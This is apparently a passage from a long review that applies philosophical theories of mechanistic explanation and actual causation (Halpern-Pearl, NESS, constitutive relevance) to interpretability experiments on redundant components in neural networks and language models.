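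Baumgartner and Casini object that passing the matched experiments is sufficient but not necessary for a part to be relevant. A part that fails them may still be relevant, so the experiments can't establish that an explanation names only relevant parts. They also object that if components are just causal steps between input and output, mechanistic explanation is ordinary causal explanation. *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (Weinberger, 2017) had already made this point about similar accounts, while granting that causal intermediaries have an explanatory role. This second objection seems to matter little for neural networks, where researchers mostly want to know which intermediate steps produce an output.

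Baumgartner and Casini's own theory uses the original difficulty, that nobody can change a whole without changing its parts, to define constitution. A set of parts constitutes a phenomenon if every cause of the phenomenon also acts on at least one member of the set, if this remains true however many more causes we consider, and if no member can be dropped. A part is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

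Krickel had criticized earlier theories of this kind with the example of a hammer blow that stops a moving car and breaks its windshield. The windshield isn't part of what makes the car move. The rule against superfluous members should exclude it, because any cause that stops the car also acts on other parts. Krickel also objected that no finite number of experiments can show that every possible intervention affects the parts. Baumgartner and Casini accept this and regard their conclusions as inductive.

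### Two kidneys

Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, so if surgeons remove one, the other compensates. Craver and colleagues regard both kidneys as components, but concede that their inhibitory experiment would detect neither unless the system were under heavy strain.

The problem also affects components that aren't redundant. A component passes the matched experiments only if noising it breaks the behavior and denoising it restores the behavior. The inputs of an OR gate fail the first requirement, and the inputs of an AND gate fail the second. So the experiments can't confirm any input in either toy network, even though both inputs of the AND network are necessary.

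Krickel's account handles AND gates better because it holds other causes at their actual values. With B held at 1, changing A changes the output of the AND network. In the OR network, changing either input alone makes no difference, so neither A nor B counts as part of the mechanism. The account also works for a backup that stays idle until the main part fails. Holding the backup at its idle value stops it from compensating, so changing the main part changes the output.

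Couch and Jens Harbecke, another philosopher of science, take a different approach, adapted from J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. On their account, a part is relevant if it is a necessary element of some set that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if the phenomenon can occur without that part. Couch argues that manipulability is a way to find out whether a part is relevant, not what makes it relevant. Craver and colleagues now draw the same distinction, treating experiments as evidence that a part is relevant and causal betweenness as the relation that makes it so.

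Applied to the toy networks for the output 1, the accounts give these results:

| Account | A and B in the OR network | A and B in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Matched experiments (Craver and colleagues) | No verdict | No verdict |
| Cause and effect of stages (Krickel) | Neither is relevant | Both are relevant |
| Needed element of a sufficient set (Couch, Harbecke) | Both are relevant | Both are relevant |
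| Member of a minimal constituting set (Baumgartner and Casini) | Both are relevant | Both are relevant |

Baumgartner and Casini apply their theory to the kidneys and conclude that both are constituents, possibly as members of different minimal sets.

The components that are relevant in Couch and Harbecke's sense can differ greatly from those in a minimal circuit. The six-component XOR network has five sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Every component except v₆ belongs to at least one of these sets. An explanation that includes all and only the relevant components would therefore have five, while the smallest sufficient circuit has one.

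Under the looser tolerance, the circuit with neuron 86 in place of interneuron 1167 is sufficient but fails without neuron 86, so neuron 86 is relevant by the same approach. Under the stricter tolerance, that circuit isn't sufficient, so it no longer supports the claim that neuron 86 is relevant.

This way of handling redundancy has drawbacks. Finding one faithful circuit doesn't reveal which other sufficient sets exist, and Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that finding them all would be impractical in a large network. The account also includes a spare part in the mechanism even if it has never been active, because it could do the job if the main part were gone. That seems reasonable for explaining how a system is able to do something, but odd for explaining what produced a particular output. Craver and colleagues find the approach promising for redundant mechanisms, but say it must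 still be combined with their own account, which concerns particular events.

### What neuroscientists mean by "sufficient"

Neuroscientists also argue about whether necessity and sufficiency are the right criteria. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay writes that researchers usually conclude that a group of neurons is necessary for a function if the function fails when they inactivate the group, and sufficient if the function returns or grows stronger when they restore or overactivate the group.

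Lindsay's example is a brainstem structure that researchers have called necessary and sufficient for the structure of mouse cries. A mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry, so activating the brainstem structure isn't logically sufficient. The same objection applies within the brain. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit works, and experimenters seldom know the neuromodulatory state of the regions between the stimulated neurons and the behavior. A slightly different experiment may put those regions in a different state and lead to a different conclusion about the same neurons.

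She concludes that sufficiency is always conditional and that researchers should study the conditions. She also reports a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing". "Inducing" would also accurately describe the result of a denoising experiment, since the rest of the network is still running.

The faithfulness test supports a stronger claim because it disables everything outside the circuit. Network researchers can do this and record every activation, but neuroscientists can't do the same with a living brain. Lindsay says that neuroscientists almost never know the full set of conditions that together produce a behavior, partly because they can't measure what happens downstream. Claims about networks still depend on the replacement values and the prompts, but researchers can state those conditions exactly. When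 Miller and colleagues changed the ablation method and got a different score for the same circuit, they could identify which condition had made the difference.

Lindsay also objects that looking for necessary and sufficient parts treats a behavior as a thing with a list of ingredients, a problem that better measurement wouldn't remove. She would rather treat behavior as a process and build a model that reproduces the system's dynamics, including how they can change. Results from lesions and stimulation would still be useful, but as evidence for the model rather than as the conclusion.

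### Neural networks as mechanisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, by finding the functional components and working out how they are organized. Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters.

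To find out what the neurons do, Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that activate each one as strongly as possible, and grouped neurons that respond to similar things. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors toward the input. The curve detectors might have been responding to particular curved objects instead of curves, so the researchers tested them on synthetic images and found that fill and color made no difference. Finally, they built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand to match their account of the circuit, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

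Unlike ablation, this reconstruction shows that the described steps are sufficient to detect curves, so it tests the researchers' understanding as well as their choice of parts. To measure how much InceptionV1 relies on the detectors when it classifies images, researchers would also have to disable them in the full network.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), calls the same strategy decomposition, localization and recomposition. Researchers divide a task into steps, find the parts that perform each step, and put the parts back together in a model. The parts need not be neurons. In one of Rabiza's examples, researchers at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns of activation, which a blinded human evaluator found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

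Rabiza also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism. Strict versions of the philosophy require an explanation to include every causally relevant physical detail, but a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza answers that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit some structural detail. For most questions about a model's decisions, the missing detail doesn't matter, but it would if, for example, a chip was too slow for the image recognition in a self-driving car.

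Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers are seeking mechanistic explanations in exactly the philosophers' sense. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the correct one, and a component at one level can have its own mechanism at the level below. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

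Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more specific standard, requiring explanations to be about the model itself and not a larger system built around it, to refer to real entities, to trace a continuous causal process, and to be falsifiable. They also call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is what Wang and colleagues measured, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

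In the OR network, an explanation that includes only A is behaviorally faithful when X = 1, because A alone produces the right output. But it leaves out B, which is also active, so it only partly matches what happens inside the network. By this standard, a minimal sufficient circuit can be an incomplete explanation even when its faithfulness score is perfect.

These four works agree that an explanation should describe what the parts do and how they work together. A list of components would not be enough, even if it did well on tests of necessity and sufficiency. The works differ over what makes a description good. Kästner and Crook want it to reveal enough of the system's overall organization to predict what the system will do in new situations. Rabiza allows different amounts of detail for different audiences.

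Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model's internal structure contains a unique underlying explanation for researchers to uncover, while Williams and colleagues think that several decompositions can be equally legitimate. These views are closer than they sound, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for, and Williams and colleagues require the named components to play real causal roles. Both groups could accept one account of a model in terms of attention heads and another in terms of neurons. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi would treat the two accounts as closer or more distant approximations to the same explanation, whereas Williams and colleagues would choose between them according to the task.

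## What do theories of actual causation say when causes are redundant?

The accounts of mechanisms disagree about the OR network, where either of two parts would have been enough. People who study actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, have the same trouble. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year.

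### Two rocks and one bottle

On the simplest account, called but-for dependence, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Lawyers use this test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Collins observes in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that her throw seems to count as a cause if and only if the bottle wouldn't have shattered if she hadn't thrown. Ordinary ablation of a single component is also a but-for test.

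Now suppose Billy also throws. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and each would have broken the bottle alone, the shattering is overdetermined. The bottle would still break without either one of the throws, so neither passes the but-for test. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the case is called preemption. Her rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. Almost everyone would say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't, but again neither passes the test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that neurons can be redundant in both of these ways, so researchers who test them one at a time will miss causes.

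Lewis's 1973 theory requires only a chain of dependences between cause and effect, not direct dependence. This deals with cases where the backup drops out early, such as one that Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. Once the trainee's bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the trainee. The case of the rocks has no such link, because Billy's rock is still on its way until Suzy's hits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise his theory radically.

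The philosopher Ned Hall concluded that people use "cause" for two relations. An effect depends on a cause if it wouldn't have happened without the cause, and a cause produces an effect if it helps generate it through a connected process. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it. Ablating a component tests for dependence, while following the activations forward through the original run comes closer to tracing production.

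### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Mackie's analysis of causes, which Couch and Harbecke adapted for mechanisms, starts from sufficiency. In this analysis, a cause is an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A dropped match can't burn down a forest by itself, but it can together with dry wood and oxygen. The wood and oxygen would not be enough without the match, and the whole combination is unnecessary because lightning could also have started a fire.

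The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without that event. This gives a sensible answer when the two rocks hit simultaneously. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each sufficient alone, so both are causes.

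In cases of preemption, the answer depends on what "sufficient" means, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) criticizes the NESS test for leaving the term undefined. On one natural reading, a set is sufficient if the effect always follows once its members have occurred and nobody interferes with anything else. This reading would count Billy's throw as a cause even when Suzy's rock arrives first, because the bottle breaks whenever Billy throws, whether his rock or hers breaks it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) rejects a definition based on this reading for that reason.

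The repair is to look at each step separately. Halpern and Judea Pearl, the computer scientists whose definitions come next, describe the scene with three rules:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

In Beckers's version of NESS, a set of variable values is directly sufficient for an effect if, under the rule for that effect, those values guarantee it whatever values the other variables take. A direct cause is a necessary member of such a set, and all other causes work through chains of direct causes. Suzy's throw causes her hit, and her hit causes the shattering. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because it could break the bottle only through a hit that never happened.

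This version still goes wrong if Suzy doesn't throw. Billy's rock then hits because he threw and hers didn't hit. Her not throwing is linked to the broken bottle by a chain of direct causes, through her rock not hitting and Billy's rock hitting, so this version counts her inaction as a cause. Beckers finds that unacceptable. He therefore also requires that some alternative to the candidate cause would not have caused the effect along the same path or part of it. If Suzy had thrown, her throw would have broken the bottle along a path that runs only through whether her rock hits. That is part of the path from her inaction, so her inaction no longer counts as a cause. Her throw still counts when she does throw, because without it the bottle would have broken only along a path that includes Billy's hit.

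The extra condition matters for ablation experiments. Suppose researchers switch off a component and a backup takes over. Without the condition, they would have to say that the component's inactivity helped cause the correct answer.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which one applies it. Under Halpern's 2015 version, usually called the modified definition, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if

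1. the events and the outcome all occurred;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in the set had taken some other values while certain other variables were held at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Let x be the actual values of the variables X, and w the actual values of the held variables W. The second condition is that, for some choice of W and some alternative values x′, setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes the outcome false. W may be empty, so anything that passes the ordinary but-for test is also a cause under this definition.

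When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle, so her throw was a cause. No similar fact can be held fixed to make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle if he doesn't throw.

If the rocks hit simultaneously, changing one throw doesn't change the outcome, whatever else we hold at its actual value. We have to change both, so the two throws together are the cause and each is only part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because the definition distinguishes cases where either event was enough from cases where both were needed. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under this definition.

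The original definition, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, also allows us to give other variables values they didn't have. When Suzy and Billy throw simultaneously, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is his. An extra clause prevents this reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause when it is late. If the candidate cause keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the supposed changes, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives although Billy throws, so his late throw isn't a cause.

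Even so, the original definition counts too many things as causes. In an example Halpern discusses, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't. Halpern and Pearl tightened the extra clause in 2005 to exclude this case. The modified definition excludes it without such a clause. The equivalent in a network would be an active component whose signal a later gate blocks.

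Beckers proves that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is equivalent to one version of NESS, in which a set only has to be sufficient in the actual circumstances. Neither of the earlier definitions is equivalent to any version he considers.

### Verdicts on three networks

The backup network is a third toy network, alongside the OR and AND networks. In it, A copies the input X, B is X AND NOT A, and the output is A OR B. If X = 1, then A = 1, which keeps B at 0, and the output is 1. If A fails, B becomes 1, so the output is still 1. A corresponds to the trainee and B to the supervisor.

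These are the causes of the output 1 when X = 1, with A and B as the candidates. The last row uses Beckers's chains of direct causes.

| Definition | OR network | AND network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | Neither | A and B, each alone | Neither |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | A and B, each alone | A and B, each alone | A |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | A and B jointly, each only part of the cause | A and B, each alone | A |
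| NESS | A and B, each alone | A and B, each alone | A |

But-for dependence can't distinguish the OR network from the backup network, and NESS can't distinguish the OR network from the AND network. The modified definition distinguishes all three networks.

It also suggests an experiment. In the backup network, ablating A alone turns B on. If we freeze B at its original value of 0 and then ablate A, the output falls to 0. Cutting only the connection from A to the output has the same effect, because B still receives A's signal and stays off. In the OR network, cutting that connection changes nothing, since B is already on. Ablating A leaves the output of both networks at 1, but cutting this one connection shows which network has an idle backup and which has two active parts. This is one reason researchers' conclusions can depend on whether they ablate components or connections, a choice that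 Miller and colleagues list among the decisions behind a faithfulness test.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much redundancy there is. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe Hana Chockler and Halpern's graded measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. A has a responsibility of 1 in the AND network and 1/2 in the OR network, where B must change first. If ten components did the same job, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. In the backup network, A's responsibility is 1, because B only has to keep its actual value.

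### When freezing a variable misleads

Holding variables fixed can also create a dependence that seems irrelevant. Suppose A switches on a component P that would spoil a network's output, but A also cancels P's effect, so that P = A and the output is A OR NOT P. When A = 1, the output is 1. Ablating A doesn't change the output, because P switches off too. But if we freeze P at 1 and ablate A, the output falls to 0, so A is a cause under the modified definition, even though it only solves a problem that it created.

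Halpern discusses a story with this structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, which Halpern agrees is counterintuitive. He proposes disregarding situations much less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin adding poison without the antidote. But this might also change the verdict on the backup network. To show that A is a cause there, we have to imagine that A is off, X is on and B fails to respond, which violates B's rule.

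Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is one of principle, because even sophisticated counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and preemption with a strategy that gives wrong answers in other cases, such as switches. In a standard example, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way. Under Halpern's definition, whether flipping the switch caused the arrival depends on which variables we use. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause. If each track has its own variable for whether the train took it, we can hold the left track's variable at "no", and flipping the switch becomes a cause. A similar ambiguity would arise for a component that determined which of two attention heads carried a name to the output.

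### Which variables, and which alternatives?

Halpern shows that an added variable can also change the verdict on a forest fire started by both a match and lightning. The fire has the same structure as the OR network, so we can make the same change there. We add a component N = B AND NOT A, and let the output be A OR N instead of A OR B. This leaves the output unchanged for every combination of A and B. But N is 0 when A and B are both 1, and if we hold it at 0, the output depends on A. Under the modified definition, A is now the whole cause and B is no longer part of it. Since B copies X, A and N form the backup network.

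Halpern considers this desirable, because including a variable for how the fire came about indicates that we care about it. This defense is reasonable for stories, where the storyteller chooses the variables. Researchers have less freedom with a neural network, because they can check whether any component computes N, but they still choose how finely to divide the network. If N is computed inside an attention head that they treat as one unit, they can't freeze N by itself.

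Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternative values are available. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have chosen to give none, then under the modified definition she is the only cause of his death. If her only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, Jane and Julie are jointly the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role shouldn't depend on what Julie could have done instead.

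In ablation, the replacement value has the same role as Julie's alternative. Suppose a network outputs 1 if A + B is at least 1, and on some prompt A = 0.5 and B = 1. If we ablate with zeros, ablating B alone changes the output, so A isn't part of the cause. If we instead replace B with its average over other prompts, and that average is 0.5, the output changes only when we also ablate A, so A is now part of the cause even though the network and the prompt are the same.

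Under the modified definition, what counts as a cause also depends on where a component gets its value. In the OR network, A and B both copy X. If B copied A instead, ablating A would switch off B as well, and the output would fall to 0. A alone would then be the cause, even though B would send the same signal to the output as before. Beckers reports an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Under the modified definition, only the leader caused the death, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. No moral question arises for a network, but an explanation that left out B would omit one of the two components that directly produced the output. Under NESS, both A and B are causes.

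### Testing definitions against examples

Most of these objections rely on intuitions about cases, and intuitions about complicated cases are weak. In one example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all disagree with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote yes, the other three vote no, and the round-up goes ahead. Halpern and Beckers both think the causes are the two yes votes. But under the modified definition, every vote is at least part of a cause, including the three against. For instance, if the second and third people had both switched their votes, the majority would have decided against going. By the same logic, a component that pushes against an output could count as part of that output's cause.

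Halpern can recover the intuitive answer by adding variables that record which voting rule applied. Beckers prefers a definition that gives this answer without the extra variables, and he also argues that it treats similar models more consistently. He considers several models in which the output is (X AND D) OR A, and X, D and A are all 1. Under the modified definition, X is part of a cause if D and A get their values independently, or if A copies D, but not if D copies A. Beckers's preferred definition combines his notion of sufficiency with a comparison to other values of the candidate cause. Under this definition, X is a cause in all of these models.

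Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, object that researchers propose a definition that fits the known examples, then revise it when someone finds a counterexample, so nobody can be confident about cases beyond those already tested. This is especially worrying for biological and artificial neural networks, where people have few intuitions to test a definition against.

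### Actual causes in larger networks

Albantakis and colleagues instead start from general principles of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Their method measures how much the state of some units constrains the state of others one step later, averaging over every possible state of the remaining units. If all combinations of the unfixed components get equal weight, fixing A at 1 raises the chance that the output is 1 from 75% to 100% in the OR network, and from 25% to 50% in the AND network. The method gives graded answers and applies to groups of units as well as single ones. They demonstrate it on small networks, including a toy image classifier. But it covers only direct effects from one step to the next, so it can't yet trace a cause through many layers.

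Actual causes are also hard to compute. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, which is easier than under the original definition, where the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An exact search still has to try about 3ⁿ combinations for n variables, because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to respond naturally. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

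*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a more efficient search. It computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output for whole groups of combinations and discards any group that can't change the prediction. The method finds every minimal cause under the modified definition, but only among the network's input features, not its internal components. Those features must be yes-or-no variables linked by a known causal model.

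In their main illustration, a network rates a loan applicant as high-risk. The applicant's high expenses are a cause by the ordinary but-for test. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but the but-for test misses it because, in the model of this applicant, removing the negative cashflow switches on another risk factor, unsecured exposure, which keeps the rating high. When that factor is held at its actual value of "no", removing the negative cashflow does change the rating. Freezing B reveals the same kind of dependence in the backup network.

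With three minutes per case, the method finished every run with up to 28 variables, while trying all combinations stopped working after 20. Of 115 completed runs on artificial problems, 68.7% had several minimal causes, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none. Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to a network that flags households in a US food-assistance program for review, and found a median of 23 minimal causes per flagged household. When they ignored the causal links among the inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious according to their model. Even 23 causes would be a lot for a caseworker to read, so a complete set of causes isn't yet a usable explanation.

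Approximate methods give up some of these guarantees. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) proposes polynomial-time algorithms with adjustable precision. In the comparison by Strobel and colleagues, Reyd and colleagues' search method was the fastest for up to 10 variables but ran out of time on every problem with 16 or more.

Instead of searching for any combination of candidate causes and held variables that works, Urbaniak and colleagues test a random sample of combinations and average the effects to get a score. In one example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her score, and it never checked hers. If we hold fixed that she didn't fail a credit check, her gender becomes the cause,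 and the sampled score correctly ranks it above her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. But a finite sample can miss a dependence that only a rare combination reveals, and in the worst case finding it may take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

Each verdict applies to a single input. In the backup network, B is not a cause of the output 1 when X = 1. When X = 0, A, B and the output are all 0, and switching B on would change the output, so B is a cause of the output 0. To learn what the network relies on in general, researchers would have to collect verdicts over many inputs, for example by counting how often each component causes the correct answer. B would never be counted as a cause of the output 1, even though it would preserve that output whenever A failed.

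## What if several parts would each be enough?

Both components of the OR network can count as causes under definitions of actual cause, because those definitions allow a second component to change along with the first. Most experiments on real networks change one component at a time, and by that test neither A nor B has any effect.

### Causes that single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time systematically misses overdetermining causes. In everyday life, two causes that would each be enough rarely act at the same moment, which is why the simultaneous rocks seem contrived. But the neurons in an MLP layer all act at once, and some are likely to affect later components in similar ways. Mueller also cites the success of pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a model without much loss of performance.

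His main example doesn't require exact copies. Neurons A₁ and A₂ both raise the activation of a later neuron B, and either one alone brings B close to its maximum. For example, if B = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 6A₁ + 6A₂ − 3, then B is about 0.05 when both neurons are off, 0.95 when one is on, and 1.00 when both are on. With both on, ablating either neuron lowers B by only 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. A search that keeps only components with at least a tenth of the total effect would drop both and find no cause for B's activation.

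The two neurons may also have different functions. Mueller imagines that A₁ detects geographical terms, A₂ detects political terms, and B predicts the names of countries. In a narrow set of questions, the two kinds of term may always appear together, so the neurons look interchangeable, but more varied prompts could show that they differ.

Mueller argues that missing a few causes may matter even when there are so many components to search, because the causes a method misses may not be a random sample. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that overlooks redundant parts will consistently miss those kinds.

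Mueller also considers the objection that all-or-nothing examples don't carry over to networks, because activations vary continuously. A₁ still makes a difference of 0.05, whereas Suzy's throw makes none when Billy's rock hits at the same time. He replies that such small effects are still hard to find, and that researchers usually set a threshold for including a component, so graded effects are again reduced to a yes-or-no decision.

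How much this matters depends on how often the effects fall below the threshold. Mueller concedes that when several components push toward the same output, their effects often add up, so each makes a measurable difference and researchers can find them all by ablating one at a time. When he wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models, but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination.

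His remedies are to inject activations as well as remove them (denoising as well as noising) and to search over sets of components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats overdetermination as mainly a problem for causal methods such as ablation and recommends richer interventions.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

If a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset of it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each of several 12-neuron groups. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. These results show that the group matters, but not whether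 all 18 neurons are needed or whether other neurons would have worked as well.

Yavuz used smaller models and chose new groups. For each group, Yavuz ranked neurons by estimated effect, measured the actual effect of hundreds or thousands of them individually, and kept the six strongest plus the next six by estimate. The outcome measure was the margin, which is the raw score for the correct answer minus that for a chosen alternative.

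In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive. Zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

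But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from a neuron's average by 0.12 when their size was about 2.5. So the model relies on the neurons' usual output, but the experiment gives no evidence that this output contains information specific to Paris. The neurons could be supplying a constant that later components depend on, which is the worry that led Wang and colleagues to avoid replacing activations with zeros. Comparing the group with random neurons can't reveal this, because it tests only whether the group matters more than other neurons.

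The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Yavuz tested each model on 20 such questions and analyzed only those it could already answer with a margin of at least 1.

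| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions analyzed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer never required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margins, without checking what text the model would write.

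Unlike the capital-city group, these neurons had a much weaker effect on other two-step questions than on the one about Simba. But the effect was not entirely specific to Simba, because copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin.

### Enough to change an answer, or enough to produce it?

Each of the disjoint subsets is enough to change the answer but not enough to produce the original one, so they only resemble the overdetermination that Mueller was missing. Copying activations from the first-step question is a form of noising. If noising either of two subsets destroys the answer "Scar", the model needs something from both, as the AND network needs both A and B. In an OR network, noising one part would leave the answer intact. The subsets are alternatives only with respect to the new answer, "Simba", because either can produce it. Swapping the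 original and altered prompts always exchanges AND and OR in this way.

Redundant causes of "Scar" would be neurons that do little damage separately and a lot together. Yavuz found almost no pairs like this, since the joint effect differed noticeably from the sum of the separate effects in only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models. Larger subsets did somewhat less damage than the sum of their members' separate effects, whereas redundancy would make them do more. These results fit Mueller's concession that effects are often additive.

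Additive effects can also explain why disjoint subsets exist. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so we can find two disjoint sets of five. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap.

Yavuz's data show this pattern. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with margins below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with higher margins. So a model's confidence may determine whether a group seems to have interchangeable parts. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The high-margin questions may also differ from the others in ways besides margin.

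However, the study could easily have missed redundant neurons. It selected neurons by their individual effects and by gradient estimates, and both are close to zero for the inputs of a saturated OR gate. The counts therefore describe 12 preselected neurons, and the models may contain others that have the same function.

### Redundant neurons in Llama

Better evidence of overdetermination comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are important on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six substantially changes most predictions after "an", while removing six random neurons usually changes almost nothing.

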